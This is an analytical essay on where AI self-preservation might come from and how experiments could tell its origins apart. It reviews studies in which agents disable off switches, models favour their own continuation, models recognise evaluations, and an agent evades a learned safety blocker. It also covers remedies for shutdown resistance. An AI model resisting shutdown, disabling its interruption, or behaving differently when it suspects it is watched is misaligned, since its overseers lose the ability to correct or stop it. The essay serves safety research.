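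The fact that farm animals still have an instinct for self-preservation does not show how hard it would be to remove. Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and bleat when distressed, so domestication has not fully erased the instinct. He contrasts them with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten. But farmers needed animals that would look after themselves until slaughter, so they had little reason to breed the instinct out.

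In theory, a derived motive is easy to remove by changing the goal it serves. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent could let people change its goal. In a trained network, however, developers may not know what the goal is or where to find it. Training may also have produced a motive that no longer depends on the goal.

### How a means becomes an end

Learning can weaken the link between a motive and the goal it once served. One way is secondary reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because a reward has regularly followed it. A dog that gets food after every click will soon work for the click itself. The effect usually fades if the food stops.

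In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Allport (1937) argued that many human motives do not fade in this way. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A craftsman keeps doing careful work after it has stopped paying. Allport called a motive functionally autonomous if it began as a means to something else and now continues without it. He compared such a motive to a grown tree, which no longer lives off its seed.

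These everyday cases are open to other explanations. The sailor may have enjoyed the sea from the start, when he also needed the wages. Allport's animal evidence is harder to dismiss:

- Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full.
- Rats trained to take a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short one.
- An experimenter twice irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements.

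Allport admits that the ear experiment does not show whether the habit was permanent. He also discusses an objection from the psychologist William McDougall, who asked why well-practised skills do not become ever stronger motives. Adults, for example, walk well, but they usually walk to get somewhere. Allport replies that a skill supplies its own motive only while it is incomplete, as when a child is learning to walk. Lasting interests such as science or a craft keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes them.

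On that account, self-protection would be a good candidate for a lasting motive, since no agent is completely safe. But Allport attributes the force of unfinished tasks to tension and discontent, and we have no good reason to assume that training gives a network anything similar. His theory shows that a motive can outlast its purpose in humans, but leaves open whether the same happens in AI.

### How training could harden a motive

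Some reinforcement-learning systems store an estimate of how much reward tends to follow each situation. An invented example shows how such an estimate could outlast its purpose. Suppose the coffee robot learns a value for keeping its off switch out of people's reach. After each run it adjusts the value by a tenth of the error:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

A delivered coffee earns a reward of 1. If the value starts at 0 and every run with the switch out of reach ends in coffee, it climbs to 0.65 after ten runs and 0.99 after fifty. If coffee then stops earning any reward and training continues, the value falls to 0.35 after ten more runs and almost to zero after fifty. Secondary reinforcement fades here as it does in the dog. But if the developers end training after the first fifty runs, the value stays at 0.99, and a robot that acts on it will keep people away from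 the switch even if nobody wants coffee any more.

Many AI systems do not store values in this form, but training can still produce a habit in them. A robot that dodges people whenever they reach for its switch may score exactly as well in training as one that dodges only when this would help it deliver coffee. The score then does not favor the second robot, and the two behave differently only when dodging no longer helps.

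LeCun came close to describing this in the 2019 exchange when he said that AI systems of the time were trained in advance and then carried out the task "with no regards to the objective". He meant this as reassurance, since such a system could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. But it also could not detect that something it had learned no longer served the objective.

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that persists after it stops being useful. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. But this habit had nothing to do with self-protection, and the game was simple.

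A more recent experiment shows how much depends on whether learning continues. In *Artificial Id*, the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a bacterium-like body in a dish, steered by a controller with twenty parameters. Controllers lasted longer near food, and when one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over. Nobody gave them the goal of approaching food, but in one version of the dish they came to use a signal showing where it was. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the signal, so the old habit steered the body away from food. Populations that could no longer change spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Those that kept mutating found a new way of steering and recovered in all three runs.

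The habit in this experiment came from simulated selection and could still be replaced as long as selection continued. It became permanent because selection stopped, not because it had evolved. But Shkolnikov used selection, not reinforcement learning, and says the results do not establish self-preservation by an individual controller. Whether reinforcement learning can turn a useful precaution into a lasting motive in a large AI system remains conjecture.

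### Which remedies fit which origin

If an AI protects itself because it has worked out that this helps it achieve its goals, developers can change its reasons for doing so. They can give it shorter tasks, provide a backup, or make it unsure what people want, as in the Off-Switch Game. Drexler suggests dividing large projects among systems that draft plans, people who choose between the plans, and other systems that carry out narrow tasks with limited authority. He says this reduces risk without eliminating it. It would help because few of the systems would have both a long-term goal and the power to prevent a shutdown.

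In Human Progress, Boudry proposes a rule that any resistance to shutdown "will set your reward function to zero". The rule's effect on a planner depends on how likely people are to notice the resistance. Suppose that resisting has no other penalty and always works, but people notice it with probability *d* and then cancel the reward. Resisting is worth 1 − *d*, and leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before. With a one per cent risk of shutdown at each step, the robot will comply on a ten-step errand if *d* is above about 10 per cent, and on a hundred-step errand if *d* is above about 63 per cent.

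The same rule would not change a habit in a finished model, because setting the reward to zero has no effect on parameters that no longer change. Telling the model that the coffee is no longer needed would not change the habit either, if the habit does not depend on the coffee. Allport says of human phobias and tics that "Merely disclosing their roots does not change their independent activity." One of his examples is a writer who traced his phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive and was no less afraid afterwards.

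Correcting a habit takes more training, in which the system repeatedly meets situations that trigger the habit and learns to respond differently. The situations have to vary, because a robot that has learned to leave one red button alone may still dodge someone reaching for a plug. Boudry and LeCun both favour correcting AI through training. LeCun expected autonomous systems to need "a trainable part in their objective", so that their handlers could teach them to behave.

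It would be better not to reward the habit. If developers score every interrupted run as a failure, training will favour whatever prevents interruptions. They could instead give an interrupted run the score it would probably have earned. If the robot delivers coffee in 80 per cent of uninterrupted runs, an interrupted run would count as 0.8, and the robot would gain nothing on average by avoiding interruptions. The estimate has to be accurate, because a score of 0.9 would reward the robot for getting itself switched off.

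Prevention is also the best remedy for a drive that evolved in AIs copying themselves without supervision. Boudry thinks self-replicating AIs should probably be banned. A ban would help keep blind selection from producing a survival instinct, but it would not affect a single machine that had worked out why it should prevent itself from being switched off.

Using the wrong remedy can hide the problem. If developers punish a planner for resisting shutdown during training but leave its reasons for resisting in place, it may learn to resist only when nobody is watching. Changing the goal also fails if the resistance is a habit. If the robot still guards its switch after its owner has given up coffee for good, it has to be retrained, because shortening its errands will not remove the habit.

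## How can one test which origin explains a trait?

A robot that guards its off switch from habit may look exactly like one that has reasoned that it should. To tell them apart, someone has to change the robot's situation or training and see what happens to the behaviour.

Collecting more examples of the behaviour helps much less, because the same effect can have several causes, each enough to produce it. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill made this point in *A System of Logic*, giving the example of heat, which can come from the sun, friction or electricity. This is a problem for what Mill called the method of agreement, which looks for something that all cases of an effect have in common. *Mill's Methods of Induction* gives the example of patients who have the same disease and differ in everything except that they have all gone without fresh fruit and vegetables. If the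 disease can have two causes, their diet may not be what made them all ill, because different patients may have caught it in different ways.

Every animal evolved, so studying one more species that protects itself adds very little evidence about whether evolution explains self-protection. Mill wrote that a single case that lacks something all the others have is worth more than any number of cases that have it. An AI that did not evolve is such a case.

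Mill preferred the method of difference, which compares two cases that have "every circumstance in common save one". If the effect occurs only where the extra circumstance is present, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. This holds even if the effect has other causes elsewhere, but because it may have them, the result applies only to the case tested. If an experiment showed that one robot guards its switch because of a calculation, we still wouldn't know why another robot does so, or why people fear death.

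### Changing one thing at a time

It is hard to change only one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which a cause is something we could change in order to change its effect. The change has to be "surgical", meaning it can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Giving someone a drug can fail this test, because even if the drug does nothing, taking it will be correlated with recovery when treatment has a placebo effect.

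The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set out four conditions for a proper intervention. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a robot resists shutdown because staying on is useful. Applied to this case, the conditions are:

- The experimenter's change alone determines whether staying on is useful.
- The change does not affect resistance by any other route.
- Nothing that influences the experimenter's choice also influences resistance by another route. For example, the experimenter must not give the useful condition only to the newest robots.
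- All other causes of resistance stay as they were.

An experimenter who tells the robot "stay on at all costs, or the mission will fail" breaks the second condition, because the sentence orders the robot to stay on as well as making staying on useful.

### The procedure

1. Define the trait by what the system does. "Wants to live" is too vague to count, but "edits or blocks the shutdown command after receiving it" is something two observers could agree on. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, also separate propensity, the tendency to attempt something, from capability, the ability to do it. A robot that never blocks a shutdown may simply not know how.
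2. List the possible origins. For an AI these are selection, usefulness, imitation, and direct instruction or reward.
3. For each origin, find a prediction on which the others disagree.
4. Vary one origin and keep the rest fixed.
5. Report how much of the trait disappears. "It still happened" is a poor result to report if the rate fell from 40 per cent to 2.

People often skip the third step. We learn little from finding that an animal flees from danger, because selection and usefulness both predict it. We learn more from the honeybee. When a worker stings a mammal, the barbs of her sting usually catch in its skin, and tearing herself away kills her. If workers defended themselves only because staying alive was useful to each of them, they would not sting mammals. Selection can explain the sting because workers rarely breed, and most copies of their genes reach the next generation through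 the queen and other relatives they defend.

The table gives the predictions for resistance to shutdown.

| Origin | When staying on no longer helps | When the task gets longer | Form of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Continues | Changes only if length mattered to the system's ancestors | Suited to past dangers |
| Usefulness, worked out by planning | Stops | Increases | Suited to the present situation |
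| Imitation | Continues if the scene resembles human stories | Little change unless the scene becomes more dramatic | Pleas, farewells and talk of death |
| Instruction or reward | Continues if the instruction stands or a habit has formed | Depends on what the instruction or reward covered | Suited to the order or the training tasks |

These are tendencies, and a real system could have a mixture of origins. Four tests make use of the differences.

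### Removing the usefulness

If a trait depends on its present usefulness, it should disappear when it stops being useful. Psychologists test fear in a similar way. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes a common design in which they show people pictures and follow some with an electric shock. They measure the response by how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases as people sweat. When the shocks stop, the pictures no longer signal a shock, and the response usually fades. Researchers have found that it fades more slowly for pictures of snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms.

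For the coffee robot, the experimenter could cancel the order or provide a second robot that is certain to finish the job. If the first robot still resists shutdown, the present usefulness of staying on does not fully explain its resistance. The experimenter should check that the robot has registered the change, for instance by asking it what will happen to the coffee if it is switched off, since it may still think the order stands. Even then, the test does not show whether the resistance comes from habit, imitation or an evolved drive.

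*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test that changes the model's role. The model sees the same performance figures twice, once as a system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. An impartial adviser would give the same advice both times, so the researchers count how often the model recommends keeping the old system when cast as the old one and installing the new system when cast as the new one.

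This is a good use of the method of difference, but the swap also changes whose side the model is on. A lawyer who changes sides changes her arguments too, even though her survival isn't at stake. The experimenter could add a version in which the model speaks for someone else's software. If its advice flipped just as often in that version, the explanation would be side-taking rather than self-preservation.

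### Removing selection

Biologists cannot remove natural selection from an animal's history. They can study animals that have lived without predators for many generations, but fear is also no longer useful to those animals, so the selection for fear and its usefulness have changed together.

AI developers can come much closer, because they can start with random parameters, train a single agent without competition between copies, and use no human data. If the agent still comes to protect itself, the behaviour does not need natural selection. For this test to work, the reward must not favour self-protection, as it would if interrupted runs counted as failures.

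A negative result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have no way to affect its shutdown, or its horizon may be too short for shutdown to matter. The experimenter should first show that the agent can prevent a shutdown when directly rewarded for doing so, preferably using a separate copy of the agent so that this training does not affect the test.

Developers can vary training text in the same way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes language models trained on different versions of the same answers. In one version, the model explained why its continued operation mattered. A "stripped" version removed the model's personal stake but still recommended continuing and gave practical reasons. Each trained model then went through the same 36 scenarios, in which a second model talked to it for up to eight turns and a third scored its self-preservation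 from 1 to 10. Models trained on the version with the personal stake scored highest.

Because the scenarios stayed the same, the training text is a good explanation of the difference. But the texts were meant to teach self-preservation, so the experiment is mainly evidence about direct training. It does not measure how much of the trait a model would pick up from ordinary novels and news reports.

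### Looking for marks of the past

An evolved trait may suit the conditions it evolved in better than it suits present ones. Road traffic kills more than a thousand people a year in Britain, while wild snakes there almost never kill anyone. If people learned their fears only from present danger, they should fear cars far more than snakes. *Are We Afraid of Different Categories of Stimuli in Identical Ways?* summarises the preparedness model, in which people learn to fear ancient dangers such as snakes more easily than recent ones such as guns and motorcycles, and lose those fears more slowly.

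A stronger response to snakes than to flowers could simply be a response to danger, since flowers are harmless. Guns and faulty electrical equipment are better comparisons because they are also dangerous but are too recent for natural selection to have shaped a fear of them. Some studies have found that fear of animals also outlasts fear of these modern objects.

Support for the preparedness model has varied, according to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*. *Understanding animal fears* reports that perceived unpredictability accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how much people feared different animals. Any learner might come to fear things that move suddenly and unpredictably, whatever its ancestors faced. But the study compared animals with one another, so it doesn't explain why people would fear snakes more than cars, which can also be unpredictable.

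If an AI picked up self-preservation from human writing, it should show human concerns. A model that begs for its life, mentions its children or says it is afraid of the dark is repeating concerns it has no use for. An AI that preserves itself as part of a plan would be more likely to copy its files or change a setting, and would accept losing one copy if another could carry on. The experimenter should look at actions as well as words, because a language model has to explain even a purely practical decision in human language.

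### Varying the horizon or the stakes

A planner should resist shutdown more when it has more to lose. The coffee robot, for example, would accept a larger penalty for disabling its switch on a longer errand. An experimenter could keep the risk of shutdown at one per cent a step, set the penalty at 30 per cent of the coffee's value, and vary only the number of steps. A robot that calculates would leave the switch alone on short errands and disable it on errands of 36 steps or more, where the risk of losing the coffee exceeds 30 per cent. A robot acting from a fixed habit would have no reason to change its behaviour at that point.

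Selection can also produce a graded response, so such a response does not prove planning. Pacific salmon that die after spawning act as if they had worked out that they have no later breeding to save themselves for, but they do this without calculating anything. Castrated kokanee, a lake-dwelling Pacific salmon, can survive for years after others of their age have spawned and died, so the bodily changes that come with breeding seem to trigger the decline.

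To tell whether a system is planning or acting on a built-in disposition, as a salmon does, the experimenter has to change the stakes for a single individual in a way that neither evolution nor training prepared it for. For example, the experimenter could tell a robot that a replacement will finish its errand, provided the robot never met such announcements in training. If its resistance drops at once, the robot is probably working out the consequences.

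### A worked example

Suppose researchers train two language models that differ only in whether their training text includes human survival stories. They then give each model tasks in which staying switched on is useful and tasks in which it is not. The invented figures below show how often each model resists shutdown.

| | Trained on survival stories | Not trained on survival stories |
|---|---|---|
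| Staying on is useful | 40% | 25% |
| Staying on is not useful | 12% | 2% |

The 2 per cent in the last cell is the background rate, which might come from mistakes or from some origin that nobody listed. Usefulness alone raises the rate from 2 to 25 per cent, an effect of 23 percentage points. The stories alone raise it from 2 to 12 per cent, an effect of 10 points. If the two effects simply added up, both together would give 2 + 23 + 10 = 35 per cent. The actual rate is 40, so the interaction is 5 points:

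40 − 25 − 12 + 2 = 5

The model trained on stories might have learned ways of resisting from them that it uses mainly when it has a reason to. The researchers should check for this by instructing both models to resist and comparing how well they do it. If only the model trained on stories can do it, the stories gave it the ability to resist as well as the tendency.

*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) quotes a definition of synergism as the existence of cases "in which both risk factors are needed for the effect". In the example, out of every 100 runs with both origins present, at most 25 would also have ended in resistance with usefulness alone, and at most 12 with the stories alone. Those add up to at most 37, but 40 runs ended in resistance, so at least 3 needed both origins and so fit this definition. Some of the others may be overdetermined, meaning that either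 origin would have been enough by itself.

Pearce and Greenland distinguish this from statistical interaction, which depends on the choice of mathematical model. Here the combined effect is larger than expected in percentage points but much smaller than expected in ratios. Usefulness alone multiplies the background rate by 12.5 and the stories alone multiply it by 6, so together they would multiply it by 75. That would give an impossible 150 per cent, compared with the actual 40.

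A small interaction is also hard to measure. With 100 runs in each cell, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 7 points, more than the interaction itself. The researchers would need about 850 runs in each cell to bring the 95 per cent margin of error down to 5 points. They could detect the 23-point effect of usefulness with far fewer runs.

### Why there is no single answer to "what share?"

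It is tempting to ask how much of the 40 per cent is due to usefulness and how much to the stories. One could start from the background rate and add the origins one at a time, but the answer depends on the order:

| Order | Points credited to usefulness | Points credited to the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness first | 23 | 15 |
| Stories first | 28 | 10 |

Both rows add up to the full rise of 38 points. They differ in which origin is credited with the 5 points that appear only when both origins are present. We could split those points equally, but that would be a convention, and no further experiment could show that it was correct.

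The explanatory load of each origin is the share of the trait that would disappear without that origin, so it has a definite value here. Removing usefulness lowers the rate from 40 to 12 per cent, so 70 per cent of the resistance disappears. Removing the stories lowers it from 40 to 25 per cent, so 37.5 per cent disappears. These loads add up to more than 100 per cent because some of the resistance needs both origins, so it disappears when either one is removed.

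In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin illustrates this point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one only prepares the mortar for the other to use, we can't find out who did more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Lewontin was writing about the common practice of asking how much of the variation in a trait comes from genes and how much from environment.

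He also showed that the answer depends on the conditions in the sample. If the researchers had used only one-step tasks, usefulness would have had almost no effect, and the stories would have looked like the main origin. On hundred-step tasks, the same two models could give the opposite result. Researchers should therefore report the length of the tasks, the risk of shutdown and what a model loses by resisting.

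The two factors can still be compared. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) notes that one factor may be responsible for more variation in a population, even where it makes no sense to single it out in an individual case. In the invented example, usefulness has the larger effect in either order. But in the study of animal fears, unpredictability accounted for 98 per cent of the variation and uncontrollability for 94 per cent. The variation they account for must overlap almost completely, so we cannot tell from these figures which matters more.

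### What spoils the tests

Leading prompts can produce the behaviour an experimenter is looking for. Summerfield and colleagues compare some research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could use sign language. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. An AI told to reach its goal "at all costs" has been prompted much more explicitly.

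Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of simulated agents were running out of energy and could attack each other or share. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. All the attack rates reported for this scenario are multiples of one sixth, so each condition may have had only six trials. The word "game" could have cued a different story or made survival seem less important. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the word and the stakes independently.

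Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem, because a model told both to finish a set of maths problems and to let itself be shut down halfway cannot obey both instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model disregarded the later message in 15 per cent of dessert trials and 17 per cent of shutdown trials, only 2 percentage points would be specific to shutdown.

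A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Ofria's digital organisms did when they stopped replicating in the test environment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six language models for signs of such recognition. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed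 to recognise the evaluation.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the results most when it differs between conditions. If the model is equally cautious in all four cells of the worked example, the rates will be too low, but an effect of usefulness may still appear. If only the scenarios in which staying on is useful look like tests, the model's caution could hide that effect completely. The experimenter should therefore measure how much each condition looks like a test to the model.

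Loosely defined traits make results hard to combine. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of cheating at chess that counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although such a move could just be a bad one. Self-preservation is also loosely defined. Of the studies described above, one scored how strongly models argued for their own continuation, another counted changes of advice, and a third counted attacks on a rival. Imitation might explain why models argue for their own continuation without explaining why they attack a rival.

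In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI systems from mid-2025 or earlier. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings were likely to apply outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last question. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties.

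## What do agents trained without human data show?

Developers train some artificial agents by reinforcement learning, starting from random parameters and using no human writing. These agents also have no ancestors, so if one comes to protect itself, neither natural selection nor imitation can be the reason.

A fair test does not reward survival itself, and it lets the agent influence when its run ends. Few experiments also avoid counting interrupted runs as failures, so most can show that rewarding something else produces self-protection, but not that an agent would work out for itself that it needs self-protection.

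### The sign of the reward

Suppose an agent can stop now and get 0, or keep working for *n* steps at a cost of 0.05 each and then earn 1. Carrying on is worth:

1 − 0.05*n*

Carrying on is worth 0.5 if the job takes ten steps and −0.5 if it takes thirty, so the agent continues in the first case and stops in the second. Someone who saw only the short job might think the agent had a will to live, and someone who saw only the long one might think it wanted to die.

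This reversal indicates a derived motive. If the agent also placed a value of 0.6 on staying on for its own sake, carrying on with the thirty-step job would be worth 0.1 and the agent would continue. It would give up only on jobs of more than 32 steps, instead of more than 20. How far an agent continues past the point where the work alone is worth doing therefore measures any separate value it places on survival.

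Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a similar example in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot moves around a small grid with two exits, one with a reward of +1 and the other −1. If every step earns a reward, the best policy is to avoid both exits forever. If every step carries a large penalty, the best policy is to leave by the nearest exit, even the bad one. As an invented example, suppose the bad exit is one step away, the good one is five steps away, and each step carries a penalty of 2. Leaving by the bad exit gives −2 − 1 = −3, and leaving by the good one gives −10 + 1 = −9.

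In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. For this agent, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. The agent therefore avoids an action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and another action has an expected reward above 0, but takes it if all rewards are negative.

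Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it can if the agent can die. Suppose one job gives a reward of 0.6 a step, another gives 0.2, and death gives 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the jobs give −0.4 and −0.8, and the first is still better by 0.4. But death goes from the worst of the three options to the best, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from and so still gets 0.

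The ideal agent protects itself only when the rest of its life is worth more than 0, unlike an animal with an evolved fear of death.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the effect as a safeguard by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, because somebody would have to give it a fairly harmless way to die. They also warn against expecting every agent to behave like their ideal one, which no computer could run.

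A learning agent can also fail at the task of shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that mistakes useful steps for rewards in themselves. Such an agent would count each step towards shutdown as a small success, and may stay on to collect more of them. This possibility is theoretical, but it means that rewarding an agent for shutting down does not guarantee that it will.

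### An off switch in a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave trained agents an off switch that the agents could disable. The agent moves through a simulated warehouse one cell at a time. It loses a point at each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The shortest route passes through a cell where, half the time, the agent freezes until the run ends. A longer route takes the agent over a button that disables the freezing. Pressing the button has no reward or penalty of its own.

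*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task, gives the lengths of the two routes. The short one takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent doesn't freeze. The detour over the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that freezes loses a point at every step and finishes with −100, so the short route is worth on average:

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

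Pressing the button is therefore worth 67 points more than leaving it alone. Pressing it would be worthwhile even if the chance of freezing were only 3 per cent.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, each for a million steps. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow took the short route without pressing it.

The two agents had the same task and the same reward, but they learned from interruptions differently. A2C learns from the rewards its own behaviour brings in, so every frozen run counted against the short route. Rainbow estimates the value of each move in each situation. When the agent froze, the environment replaced its chosen move, left, with up, which kept it where it was. Rainbow recorded that moving up had gone badly and still rated moving left highly. It therefore learned to value the short route as if interruptions never happened, and without interruptions that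 route scores 42, compared with 38 for the longer one.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted this difference in theory. The difference also depended on a detail of the program, since Leike and colleagues had to change their version of Rainbow slightly so that it recorded the move the agent actually made. Disabling the switch was equally useful to both agents, but only one learned to do it, so usefulness alone was not enough to produce self-protection.

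The A2C result is still a problem for one version of the non-evolution argument. Boudry wrote that a desire for self-preservation can come only from direct programming or blind selection. If his claim also covers behaviour, A2C is a counterexample, because nobody programmed it to disable the switch and it had no ancestors that competed to survive.

One fair criticism of the task is that it punishes interruption, because a frozen agent keeps losing points. But the best route would be the same without those losses, because the short route would then average less than 21 points, still well below 38. The losses do make it harder to discourage the agent from disabling the off switch. LeCun's remedy was to add a term to the objective, and Leike and colleagues similarly suggest teaching the agent that disabling an off switch is bad. If every point counts equally, a penalty of 50, the full value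 of the goal, would not be enough. The penalty would have to be more than 67, because a frozen agent misses the goal and loses many further points.

### When dying is boring and when it pays

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to a fair test. Its agents learned in 48 Atari video games and six other environments without any reward from the environment. A network predicted what would happen after each action, and the agent's reward was the error in that prediction, so surprising scenes gave more reward than familiar ones.

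Burda and colleagues also removed a less obvious reward for survival. Training programs usually receive a signal when a run ends and count all later reward as zero. Because the reward here was prediction error, which is never negative, that signal would have made death the worst possible outcome, as in Martin and colleagues' theorem. Without it, the program treated death as just another transition from the end of one game to the start of the next.

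The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned the agent to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so dying offered a curious agent little that was new. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, but the complete wall comes back when the player runs out of lives.

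The study mainly measured game scores, which are only indirect evidence of survival. With one way of representing the screen, curious agents scored higher than agents acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In a few games, a curious agent did worse than a random one. Human designers also influenced the result by making the games more varied as a player progresses. If dying had led to a new and surprising scene each time, the same curiosity would have rewarded the agent for dying.

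Agents playing the Atari game Road Runner learned to get themselves killed, although for points and not out of curiosity. The player controls a bird that a coyote chases, and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1 and then repeat part of that level, a finding it credits to earlier work. They earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

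The agent lost one life by dying and returned to a place where it could score more. The game continued, and the agent was not escaping a loss, though people sometimes describe it as having killed itself to avoid losing later.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths with a second program, which had learned from a human overseer to block fatal moves. An early version worked until about 16 million frames of play, by which time the agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there until the coyote killed it. The blocking program probably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

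In both Breakout and Road Runner, dying sends the agent back to an earlier part of the game. The curious Breakout agent avoided dying because it had little left to learn in the earlier part, and the Road Runner agent sought dying because it could earn more points there. Neither agent needed any attitude to death itself to behave this way.

### Seeking order instead of surprise

An agent with the opposite aim can also learn to stay alive. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching situations they could predict. Without any reward for the task itself, the agents learned to play Tetris, keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and escape enemies in a maze. Falls and enemies make the world less predictable, so avoiding them increased the agents' reward.

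Curiosity and a preference for order are opposite aims, yet both can lead an agent to survive, which is some evidence for instrumental convergence. But both results depend on what the simulation counts as death. A machine that is switched off meets no surprises, so an agent that seeks order might prefer to be off if the reward counted that as a perfectly predictable state.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on agents that try to keep their actions and surroundings as varied as possible. In simple simulations, these agents avoid death because it leaves them no actions to vary. In a more realistic physical model, a dying body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases disorder. Such an agent should then find death attractive, unless its designers have built in a distinction between the agent and the rest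 of the world.

### Locked ramps and boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The experiment shows how agents can come to control resources without being rewarded for having them. It offers no evidence about self-preservation, because each game lasted 240 steps whatever the agents did.

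One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and two ramps. The hiders had the first 96 steps to prepare while the seekers could not move. After that, each hider earned 1 point a step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Moving, locking and unlocking objects earned no points directly.

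The two teams learned in response to each other:

- At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place.
- After another 75 million games, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls.
- Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move.
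- By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

The hiders learned to lock up boxes they weren't going to use, but only after the seekers had found a use for those boxes. Locking them up denied resources to an opponent, which makes sense in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Someone who saw only the last stage might call this greed, but the experiment provides no evidence that the hiders would have kept collecting boxes without an opponent.

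The agents competed but did not reproduce. In the main experiments they all shared one set of parameters, which reinforcement learning adjusted. Rivalry over resources can therefore arise without natural selection. It did need a suitable environment and a great deal of training. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the later strategies appeared.

### Training agents not to prefer longer runs

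These experiments are several years old. More recent work with agents trained from scratch has concentrated on preventing resistance to shutdown, which it treats as likely to arise from a preference for longer runs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) placed simple agents in grids that contained coins and a button that delayed the end of the run. An agent that cares only about coins has a reason to press the button if the detour lets it collect more coins overall.

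*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents controlled by neural networks. The training penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent does best by choosing a length at random each time and collecting as many coins as that length allows.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains how Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality between lengths. For each available length, they multiply the probability that the agent chooses it by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, then add up the results and reverse the sign. If the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time, the score is 1, the highest possible. If it chooses the longer run nine times in ten, the score is about 0.47. If it always chooses the same length, the score is 0, even if that length is the shorter one, because the method is meant to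 prevent agents from seeking shutdown as well as from resisting it.

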